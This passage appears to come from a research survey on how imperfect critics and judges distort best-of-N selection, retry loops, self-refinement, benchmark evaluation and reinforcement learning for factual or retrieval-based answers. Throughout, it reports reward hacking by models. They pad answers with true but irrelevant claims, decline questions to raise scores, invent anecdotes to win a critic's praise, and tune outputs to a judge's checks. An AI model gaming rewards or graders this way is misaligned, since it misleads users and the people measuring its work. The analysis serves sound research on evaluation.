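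Selection is still worthwhile in this example because quality keeps rising with N, even though the critic has a selection error of 25%, meaning that it scores the worse of two answers higher a quarter of the time. However, the critic's own score overstates the gain. A judge with errors of the same size, but unrelated to the critic's, would give 1.25 on average. If the judge's errors have a correlation of r with the critic's, the average is 2.5 · (1 + r)/2, which is 1.75 when r is 0.4.

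Selection happens both while a RAG system generates an answer and while developers build the system. Self-RAG chooses between candidate sentences as it generates, and a developer might try 16 prompts and keep the one the critic rates highest. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of the random error from the comparison between prompts, but it doesn't remove errors that recur from question to question, such as the critic overrating answers with many citations.

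### When more answers make the result worse

Quality never falls in the table because the critic's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality. Suppose that one answer in 100 instead contains a pattern that the critic greatly overrates, perhaps a string of easy citations on words taken from the question. The pattern adds 10 points to the score but is unrelated to quality. The chance that a batch contains at least one such answer is 15% for 16 answers and 63% for 100, and the critic always picks one if it is present. Going from 16 answers to 100 then raises the chosen answer's average score from 3.6 to 7.9 but lowers its average quality from 1.07 to 0.77.

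*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result about how the size of the errors affects selection. If the errors are independent of quality and extreme ones are very rare, as in a normal distribution, answers with ever higher scores also have ever higher quality, provided that quality has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are much more common, an extremely high score is most likely due to an extreme error, and the average quality of answers with such scores approaches that of unselected answers.

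They found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, which are trained to score answers. But they think real errors are probably not independent of quality, so their more reassuring theorem may not apply.

Accuracy can fall without any extreme errors. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Right answers may score better on average while the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. In a small batch the averages matter most, but in a large one the spread does. If the scores of right and wrong answers are normal with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one when the number of answers is roughly

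n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

For instance, let right answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 answers, and few developers would ever reach it. If it is 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7. (The approximation is rough for numbers as small as that.)

Whether a second answer helps depends only on how often the critic scores a right answer above a wrong one. A critic that makes few selection errors when tested on pairs of answers may therefore still reduce accuracy when the system chooses among 100.

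Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score maths and coding answers, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more. In some settings, accuracy rose with the number of answers and then fell. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, saw the same rise and fall on GSM8K, and proved that best-of-N with an imperfect reward model can get worse once N passes some threshold. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier work found that combining several reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it.

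None of these experiments used retrieved passages, but a faithfulness critic could plausibly produce the spread that causes the decline. Fabricated wrong answers should score low, while wrong answers that repeat an outdated page word for word may get the highest possible score. In the invented drug trial, a system that samples enough drafts will eventually produce one that states the March closing date exactly as the register page does, and it is likely to select that draft.

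### Trying again until the critic accepts

Many critics return a verdict or a probability, so no score can be extreme. But the system may keep rewriting an answer until the critic accepts it, and each rewrite is another chance for the critic to accept a wrong answer.

Suppose the critic accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The system is given 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones, and its attempts are right on 90% of the easy questions and 5% of the hard ones.

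| Invented results for 2,000 questions | One attempt | Attempts until the critic accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 855 | 1,101 |
| Wrong answers | 315 | 899 |
| No answer | 830 | 0 |

The extra attempts add 246 right answers and 584 wrong ones. If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, the total score falls from 540 to about 200. The easy questions mostly pass at the first attempt, so further attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where 86% of the answers the critic accepts are wrong. More computation can't lower that percentage because the same critic judges every new attempt.

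In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on programming tasks. Each model wrote solutions until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, which served as the critic. A larger set of hidden tests then checked whether that solution was correct. Weaker models more often wrote solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the calculation penalized false acceptances, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and zero for some weak models, even with no penalty for computation.

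Stroebl and colleagues point out that this gap would have been invisible if the ordinary tests had also served as the benchmark, because every accepted solution would have counted as correct.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of maths problems, likewise found that the more attempts a problem needed, the more often its accepted answers were wrong. Language-model judges found fewer of these wrong answers than human experts did. The problem also occurs outside maths and code. The cardiology system also rewrote its answers until its verifier had almost no objections left, and errors remained.

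### A model that grades and revises its own essays

Revision can exploit a critic's errors faster than sampling does, because the model revising the answer sees the critic's comments and can aim for whatever the critic rewards. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. Both models are outdated and the task involved no retrieval, so the results are of historical interest, but the design separates causes that are usually mixed together.

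The experiment began with 23 human-written college application essays. One model acted as both critic and writer. In each of five rounds, it scored the essay from 1 to 10 using a written rubric, suggested changes, and revised the essay in response. Three human annotators scored each version with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same run. A fresh copy of the model also scored each version without the earlier exchange in its context.

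With GPT-3.5, the critic and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. As the essays were revised, the critic's scores rose well above the annotators'. In the last round, the annotators' scores fell while the critic's stayed high. The fresh copy's scores remained close to the annotators', so GPT-3.5 could grade these essays roughly as people did. The critic's scores were inflated because it had been involved in the revisions.

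The annotators and the critic agreed well only on grammar and punctuation, where both kept giving higher scores. On the other criteria, such as depth, detail and style, the annotators saw no further improvement after the first revision, or saw the essay get worse.

Pan and colleagues print one of GPT-3.5's runs in full, in which the critic's score rose after a small revision. The critic scored an essay about leading a school choral speaking team on five criteria. The average was 5.8 for the original and 7.6 for the first revision. In the second revision, the writer reworded the opening and added two general sentences about leadership. The average rose to 8.6, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The writer then returned the essay unchanged, but the average fell to 8.0 and the score for detail fell from 9 to 7. A developer who saw only the scores could have attributed either change to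 a revision.

In a run with GPT-4, the critic suggested that an essay about happiness needed personal examples, and the writer added a lonely semester at college that was not in the original. The critic praised the anecdote, raised the score for depth from 7 to 9 and asked for more. The writer then added a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. A RAG critic could encourage fabrication in the same way if it asks for more detail than the passages contain and doesn't check the new detail against them.

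Overall, GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did, and in the later rounds the human scores rose towards the critic's. More capable models might be less prone to the problem, but a comparison of only two models, which differ in more than size, cannot establish this.

The other factor was shared context. Pan and colleagues let the writer and the critic each see either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the critic's scores diverged from the annotators', more with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of context alone can't explain this, because the unequal pairs saw more rounds in total than the pair that saw one each. The researchers suspect that when a model plays both roles and reads the same history in each, it misreads the rubric in the same ways.

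That explanation fits the results, but with only 23 essays, the lack of a statistically significant gap is weak evidence that the gap had disappeared. The study also never used different models as writer and critic, so it doesn't show whether a critic from another model family would have prevented the inflation. It does give developers a reason to have a fresh session score the final answer.

### A judge that the systems use as a component

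The fresh copy of GPT-3.5 was a useful judge because it had no part in the revisions. An evaluation loses this independence if the systems being compared have already used the same judge to choose their output. If the judge is public, this can happen across a whole field.

*UMBRELA* (2024) describes such a judge, an open-source tool that uses a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. Its validation tests used GPT-4o. TREC's 2024 RAG track used the tool alongside human assessors. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found that the assessors applied stricter criteria than the tool, but that the two sets of grades ranked 75 search systems in much the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. It concluded that the automatic grades could replace fully manual ones for measuring systems' overall performance.

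Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that grading passages and ranking them are the same task. Any team could put UMBRELA's prompt into its own search engine, so UMBRELA's agreement with the assessors, measured on systems that had mostly not done this, may not last. To simulate every team doing it, they moved the passages that UMBRELA had graded highest to the top of each system's results in the track, then compared UMBRELA's ranking of the altered systems with the assessors' ranking.

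| Systems compared | Tau with human ranking, original | Tau after reordering with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | – |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |

The clearest fall is from 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems. Comparing 0.63 with 0.89 would overstate the fall, because 0.89 is the figure for all 75 systems, including the 15 weakest, which are easy to tell apart from the rest. Agreement among the best systems was already poor in the original results, and it fell by only 0.07 for the top 15 and the top 20. The figure for the top ten after the reordering is 0.38, which means that 31 of the 45 pairs were in the same order under both rankings, but no earlier figure was published for comparison. Assessors had graded only 27 queries, so all the figures for small groups are uncertain.

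The circularity is clearer in the scores than in the rankings. The track measured rankings with NDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant passages come first and lower when they appear further down. Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 under the assessors' grades.

Yet the reordering also consistently raised scores under the human grades, so a team that adopted UMBRELA as a component would have served its users better. Sharing a last step probably made the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank. Some of the lost agreement may be due to this similarity rather than to bias in the judge.

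One team entered two runs in the track that ranked high under the automatic judge, UMBRELA, but only one also ranked high under the human assessors. For the first, designed to exploit automatic grading, the team pooled the best documents from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade and compare them. It came 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under the assessors. For the second, the team reordered the track's baseline run with a grading prompt, which moved it from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA and from 9th to 4th under the assessors.

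### CRUCIBLE and knowledge of the test

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, ran a similar experiment on whole reports with citations rather than on search results. They built a RAG system, CRUCIBLE, and measured how much its scores rose as they gave it more knowledge of the evaluation.

CRUCIBLE first has a model write its own nuggets as questions with answers. It retrieves 20 documents, searches them for passages that address each nugget, and writes a self-contained sentence from each passage. It then assembles the highest-confidence sentences into a report and cites the source document for each.

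The test used 19 report requests from a pilot task at TREC 2024 and a collection of ten million Chinese, Russian and Farsi documents with English translations. Assessors read the relevant documents and wrote an average of 10 to 20 nuggets per request, without help from a language model. The judge, AutoARGUE, checks each sentence of a report for these nuggets and for support from the cited document. Both CRUCIBLE and the judge used Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model.

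CRUCIBLE was designed with AutoARGUE's measures in mind. GINGER, which also organises its reports around nuggets, was designed for a different evaluation. CRUCIBLE scored at least 16% higher than the systems designed without these measures in mind, and up to twice as high on some measures. The systems also differ in how they retrieve documents and write reports, so the gap may not come only from designing for the evaluation. Designing for a measure is a fault only if the measure leaves out something that readers need.

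In the version with access to the judge's prompts, CRUCIBLE ran AutoARGUE's own citation check on each candidate sentence before writing the report and discarded those that failed. This raised measured citation support by 18% to 20% over the basic system. Checking whether the extracted passage covered the intended nugget raised it by 24% to 33%. Filters based on nugget coverage also raised nuggets per sentence by 11% to 140%, depending on report length. Nugget recall tended to fall because a filter can only remove sentences.

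A filter that repeats the judge's check would raise the judge's score even if the filter were no good at finding bad citations. Suppose that 80 of 100 citations support their sentences, and that the check passes 90% of the good citations and 40% of the bad ones. Before filtering, the judge passes 72 good citations and 8 bad ones, so its score of 80% happens to be correct. Filtering keeps only those 80 citations. If the judge gives the same verdicts again, it passes all of them, although only 72, or 90%, are good. The judge's score rises by 20 points when the true gain is 10, so it exaggerates a real improvement, as in best-of-N sampling.

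Dietz and colleagues replaced CRUCIBLE's nuggets with the ones the assessors had written. Nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%. When they also added the judge's filters, nugget recall, nugget density, relevant sentences and citation support all scored 0.97 to 0.99.

The experiment deliberately tests the extreme case, since no honest developer would have the exact list, but a partial leak is realistic. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, CRUCIBLE generated one of the assessors' questions on its own, how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. The overlap is likely to be larger in evaluations where a language model proposes the nuggets and people only edit them, as with the automated tool that Pradeep and colleagues tested at TREC.

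Manual inspection confirmed that the sentences covered the nuggets, so the reports with near-perfect nugget scores probably do contain what the assessors wanted. But the system received the questions in advance, so the scores don't predict how it would do on a request whose nuggets it had to guess. Using a different model as the judge would not correct this, because the system would still have seen the questions.

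In the published results, a bug left the system message out of the prompts that CRUCIBLE used to extract sentences. The corrected results are in an online appendix. More importantly, all the scores come from the automatic judge, so they don't measure how much better or worse the reports became for readers.

Dietz and colleagues regard filtering as more than cheating. They compared two reports on one topic, one from the basic system and one from the version with the judge's prompts and the assessors' nuggets, and disagreed about which had more relevant facts. The basic report gave many figures on court cases and settlements, while the other identified the companies involved more clearly. One member of the team found the second report's citations more faithful, and the paper recommends that future systems adopt the citation filter. The recommendation is reasonable, but it is based on the developers'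 own reading of two reports.

Dietz and colleagues also entered versions of CRUCIBLE in several TREC 2025 tracks, with new requests. In RAGTIME, which used AutoARGUE as the judge, the citation filter raised measured support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where people graded the citations, weighted precision ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across the team's methods. They take this contrast as a sign that their filter exposed a weakness in the judge's prompt.

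The contrast is suggestive, but the two tracks had different requests and documents, and weighted precision gives half credit for partial support, so the human graders might have scored the RAGTIME reports quite differently. The spread in the human scores also shows that some of the team's methods had much better citations than others. Scores from a judge that gave every version at least 0.97 can barely reflect that difference. People would have to grade the citations in filtered and unfiltered reports on the same requests to find out how much of the rise from 0.83 to 0.99 was real.

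## Overfitting when a model is trained on the critic's verdict

Best-of-N sampling can only choose among answers the model already tends to write. If one answer in 100 contains a pattern the critic overrates, most batches of 16 won't include it. Training on the critic's verdicts removes that limit because it changes how often the model writes the pattern.

The reinforcement learning methods used here mostly compare several answers to the same prompt. Answers that the critic scores above the group's average become more probable, and the others less probable. Most procedures also penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. They try to maximise

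average reward − β · KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved and β sets the price of moving. At the optimum, a reward advantage of Δ multiplies the odds of a kind of answer by exp(Δ/β). Suppose the overrated pattern adds 10 points and all other answers score alike. Starting from one answer in 100, it would make up 7% of answers with β = 5 and over 99% with β = 1. Training usually stops short of the optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

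### How a fact-checker becomes a reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a Meta study first released in 2025, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore's claim-by-claim checking as a reward to train Llama 3.1 8B. The model wrote long answers from memory, and only the critic could search the web. The study therefore concerns accuracy without retrieval, although a developer could use the same kind of reward in a RAG system.

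The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, far too slow to score four answers to each of about 4,000 prompts. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the extraction, searches and verification in parallel, with Llama 3.3 70B as the checker. Before the reinforcement learning, they had the model write ten answers to each of 3,000 other prompts and trained it on the answers with the highest precision.

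An answer in the wrong format scores −1. Otherwise, if the critic extracts T claims and finds support for F of them, the reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W.

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to keep answers relevant and useful. λ sets the weight of detail, and μ sets the weight of relevance.

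The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favors answers with more true claims. With F/T, an answer consisting of one true claim would score 1.00, the same as an answer consisting of fifty. With F/(T + 1), they score 0.50 and 0.98.

Adding a true claim always raises this term, even if the claim is irrelevant. An answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 8/11, or 0.73. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 18/21, or 0.86. That gain of 0.13 is more than the relevance term can contribute at the study's weight of μ = 0.1.

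An early experiment produced an answer of this kind. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues trained versions of the model with different terms switched on. The table shows averages over six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

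| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

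The version trained on precision and detail did worst when GPT-4o judged the answers, although a developer who looked only at precision and the number of supported claims would probably have chosen it. The researchers found that it had inflated both measures with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

The study's headline results, a fall of 23.1 percentage points in the hallucination rate (the share of claims without support) and a 23% rise in detail, come from the version trained on precision and relevance, without the detail term. Much of the gain in precision didn't require online training. Supervised training on the selected answers raised precision by 10.9 points. Adding direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers, brought the gain to 22.8 points, but with a win rate of only 37.8%. The online reward therefore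 helped mainly by keeping answers useful while precision rose.

For the final evaluation, Chen and colleagues used the original VeriScore, which runs on different models from the training version, and replaced Llama with GPT-4o for the comparisons. This makes the evaluation less circular. But both versions of VeriScore give credit for irrelevant true claims, so a model that had learned to add them would score well on both. The researchers acknowledge that training may have adapted the model to the checker's quirks, and they had no human raters to test this.

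### Five methods under the same conditions

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods of training for factuality, including the Meta method, which they call FactGRPO. They first repeated each method in a set-up close to the original and could not fully reproduce any of them.

| Method | What training favours | Result of the rerun |
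|---|---|---|
| FLAME | A higher share of supported claims on factual requests | Biographies improved, but the win rate for helpfulness was 37.7%, against 51.2% as published |
| FactAlign | Answers with an F1@100 above the model's own average, and supported sentences | The released model gained 2.7 points; a retrained one lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, with some credit for declining | The published accuracy gain reappeared, but the released model declined 93% of questions |
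| FactGRPO | The Meta reward | Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points on two tests, against about 20 as published, and supported claims fell |
| FAITH | Short answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows | An average gain of 0.3 points, against 1.2 as published |

KnowRL's reward can encourage a model to decline questions, even though the points look sensible. A right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and declining earns 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so declining earns more whenever p is below two thirds. The published score does not show this effect because it excludes declined questions. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7% while the number of right answers fell from nine to two.

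The supervised stage before reinforcement learning can limit this tendency. When Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL themselves with that stage and the published learning rate, the model declined only 0.2% of questions near the end of training. In their four runs without the supervised stage or with the released code's learning rate, which was ten times higher, the model ended up declining nearly every question.

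To compare all five methods, the researchers applied them to Llama 3.1 8B. None significantly beat the untrained model on SimpleQA or on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. The researchers scored long answers with VeriScore, then scored them again after a language model had removed irrelevant claims. These are the results for 490 biographies.

| Method | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
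|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6 |

Only two improvements on the long-answer tests were statistically significant, and both appeared after irrelevant claims were removed. FAITH had higher precision, but its biographies averaged three words. FactGRPO's F1@20 was 1.7 points above the untrained model's, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23.

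The evidence used for checking mattered more than the choice of method. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that produced long biographies. It also moved FactGRPO from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

### Was the filler a result of training?

True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, one version of the model replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on the precision term and zero on relevance. Amatya and colleagues had left the relevance term out of the reward in that first run, but the model from a second run with the full reward behaved much the same.

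They describe this as reward hacking. The reward does encourage it, since in their data the reward rises with the number of irrelevant claims. However, among the methods that wrote at length, 36% was the lowest rate and 46% the highest, so the 36% figure doesn't show that training on this reward made the model add more filler. Meta's own comparison of reward terms is better evidence for that.

Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of factual instructions. These losses are upper limits because the filtering model was too strict. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Among the claims on which they agreed, 99% of those the filter kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant.

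The rerun of the Meta method is also weak evidence about the method. It lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, so the model had little chance to overfit to the reward or to benefit from it.

A much larger change happened before the reinforcement learning. On SimpleQA, the untrained model declined 81% of questions and answered 15% wrongly. After the full FactGRPO training, it declined 41% and answered 53% wrongly. The supervised stage alone produced nearly the same figures, so the reward formula can't be the cause. VeriScore may still have contributed, since it was used to select the examples for that stage. Those examples were long answers, and a habit of writing at length may not suit questions that the model can't answer.

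### A reward that one error reduces to zero

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington proposed a binary reward. Qwen3 32B compares a whole answer with retrieved web passages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Padding an answer with true sentences doesn't raise the reward, because an answer with a detected contradiction still gets 0 and one without already gets 1.

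The model can now raise its chance of passing by writing less. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time and one with twenty passes 36% of the time. An answer that declines always passes. The penalty for drifting from the original model is meant to counteract this. In one comparison, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers when the penalty's coefficient, β, was 0.001, but not when it was 0.003.

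They compared the reward with one based on VeriScore, after separate training runs that began with the same reasoning model.

| Qwen3 8B (2025) | Before training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers: claims without support | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Short questions: wrong answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval, a model's rating of general answers | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
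| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward shortened answers mostly by removing errors. The average biography fell from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA's obscure questions, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%. The published figures imply that right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%, because the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it did as well as before training.

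This is a better trade-off than deletion by the critics in earlier repair systems, but the comparison with VeriScore is less convincing. The researchers describe VeriScore as a reward without mentioning a relevance term. If there was none, they compared their method not with the full Meta reward but with one like Meta's precision-only version, which had also produced less useful answers.

The rule for when to stop training also makes it harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the reward. The researchers stopped a run if any general test fell by more than 10%, so they partly selected for preserved ability. Yet the published VeriScore model had lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so either the whole drop came between two checkpoints or the rule didn't apply to that model.

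Other tests suggest that the method needs to both judge the whole answer and give no partial credit. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5 still harmed general quality. Asking Qwen3 32B for a rating from 0 to 10 also harmed it, because the trained model learned to write in a style that the critic overrated.

Checking only for contradictions can also reward unsupported claims and penalize true ones. In the invented drug trial, an answer that makes up the sponsor's nationality would get full marks if no retrieved page mentions it. An answer with the true September closing date would score zero because it contradicts the outdated register page. The evaluation avoided the first error by using GPT-4.1 models to check whether each claim had support, so the gains in long answers are unlikely to come only from exploiting the training critic.

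### Rewarding the reasoning in a system that searches

The methods above train models that write from memory. *Beyond Correctness* introduces VERITAS, which trains a model that can search and rewards it for faithful reasoning as well as right answers. VERITAS builds on Search-R1, in which a model repeatedly thinks, searches and reads passages before it answers. Search-R1's original reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise.

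That reward doesn't teach a model to use what it retrieves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 56% of the reasoning that Search-R1 produced after retrieving passages on HotpotQA to be faithful to those passages. Adding a reward for correct formatting lowered the average faithfulness score over seven datasets from 61% to 36%, while exact match rose slightly, from 43.1% to 43.6%. The model often moved straight from one set of passages to the next query without discussing what it had read, and kept searching until it reached the limit.

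The full VERITAS reward is

R = exact match + 0.05·(reasoning faithful to the passages) + 0.02·(answer found in the reasoning).

The researchers gave no weight to whether a query followed from the reasoning before it, because existing systems already did well on that. They checked the last term with a string search. For the middle term, they trained Qwen2.5 14B as a critic on 24,000 labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The critic agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples, so it was at least reasonably accurate on ordinary reasoning before the model was trained on its verdicts.

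The version with only the passage reward did best. Across the seven datasets, average exact match rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and three training runs scored between 44.2% and 44.6%. The score for faithful reasoning rose from 61% to 70%. The gain was 10 points on HotpotQA but less than 1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The accuracy gain is small, but it was measured against an answer key. The faithfulness gain is harder to trust because the critic that supplied the reward also scored the result. The researchers point out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not labelled the critic's training data. That helps their assessment of earlier systems, but it doesn't provide an independent score for VERITAS after training.

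They also found that rewarding faithfulness too early could reduce accuracy. VERITAS normally trains on exact match alone for one pass through the data, then gradually introduces the faithfulness reward. When the researchers used both rewards from the start, the critic's faithfulness score reached 77%, but exact match was only 43.3%, almost the same as Search-R1's. They interpret this as reward hacking, caused by pushing the model towards faithful-looking reasoning before it had explored other ways to solve the questions.

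Part of the extra faithfulness could be real, but this is uncertain because only the critic scored that reasoning. Introducing the reward later gave better accuracy on five datasets, while using it from the start gave better accuracy on PopQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The comparison does show that a higher faithfulness score from the critic does not reliably indicate a more accurate system.

### Selection error and the direction of the critic's mistakes

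All these experiments have to estimate whether an answer really improved. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. It isn't a RAG task, but it lets researchers directly compare what a critic rewards with what a model learns.

The task is to explain decisions made by access rules, such as those that determine whether a software agent may use a tool. Each rule allows or blocks a request based on ten features, including the user's role and the target. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to work out which features were sufficient for each decision. A 4-billion-parameter model explains a decision by citing features. Its true score combines precision (the share of cited features that mattered) and recall (the share of a sufficient set that the model cited), minus deductions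 for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

Selection error is the probability that a critic prefers the worse of two answers when their true quality differs, with a tie counting as half an error. Suppose a decision depends on exactly three features. An explanation that cites two of them has precision 1 and recall 2/3, for an F1 score of 0.80. One that cites all three and five others has precision 3/8 and recall 1, for an F1 score of 0.55. A critic that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision will prefer the padded explanation, and will rate it the same as one that cites exactly the right three.

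Arunkumar and colleagues measured the selection error of several critics on explanations with known faults, then used each critic to train a model. All the models started with a true score of 0.731. Where the table has two final scores, they come from separate runs.

| Critic used for training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Are the cited features sufficient? | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
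| Recall, without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision right? | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Exact calculation with 5% random errors in reading citations | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| The same with 15% random errors | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Claude Haiku reading the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The critic that checked only for sufficiency couldn't detect padding. In the first run, it gave the trained model 0.940 on new cases, although the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, but the explanations became slightly shorter in words, so a check on length would have missed the problem.

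The padding also persisted in tests on real access policies, where the model cited nearly every feature. Its precision tied for the lowest of any version, but its combined score was the highest because those tests happened to favour high recall. Even the combined score, which defines quality in the original task, could therefore fail to reveal the damage when the cases changed.

A high selection error doesn't always do the most damage. The critic that scored only the decision ranked explanations no better than chance, but nearly every answer got the decision right. In 137 of 150 steps, the answers in each group therefore all received the same score, so training made none of them more or less probable.

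The direction of the critic's mistakes mattered too. Critics that tended to overrate explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that tended to underrate them, after the researchers adjusted for selection error and for the share of steps in which the model could learn. Damage here means how far the true score fell below that of a model trained on the exact reward. A plausible reason is that underrating good answers mostly wastes training, while overrating a kind of bad answer that is easy to produce rewards the model for producing it.

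Reruns reproduced the direction of this result more consistently than its size. In ten reruns with different software, models and settings, training on the sufficiency critic always did some damage, and in seven the damage was more than two standard errors above zero. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. Developers can use selection error as a warning about a critic, but they can't use these results to predict how much accuracy they will lose by training on it.

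Using Claude Haiku as the judge did no measurable harm. The trained model's final true score was 0.865, close to the 0.871 average for training on the exact reward. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the model to exploit Haiku, because Haiku overrated explanations at the start. Haiku's marks were inaccurate, but it usually ranked explanations correctly, and training depends mostly on rankings. This result comes from a single run with one judge. The judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited, which is easier than judging whether a web page supports a claim.

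A critic that marks answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, can also go wrong because of the rubric. If the rubric leaves out something users need, a better critic can't fix the omission. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of judges as a reference to separate the critic's failures from failures in the rubric's design.

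For a RAG system, precision over claims is one such incomplete criterion. The critic may rank an answer padded with true sentences above a shorter one that addresses the question. Its selection error on such pairs would be high even if it classified every individual claim correctly.

### Correcting the reward with audited answers

VERITAS can include accuracy in its reward because its training questions have answer keys. Questions that call for long answers rarely have them. People could judge those answers instead, but Min and colleagues paid roughly $4 to have each biography checked, and at that price a developer could probably afford to check only a sample.

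Return to the answer whose score on the precision term rose by 0.13 when the model added ten irrelevant sentences. Suppose that people audit a share q of the training prompts, and that their verdict replaces the critic's for every answer to those prompts. If they lower the score of a padded answer by 0.50, the average benefit of padding is

(1 − q)·0.13 − q·0.50.

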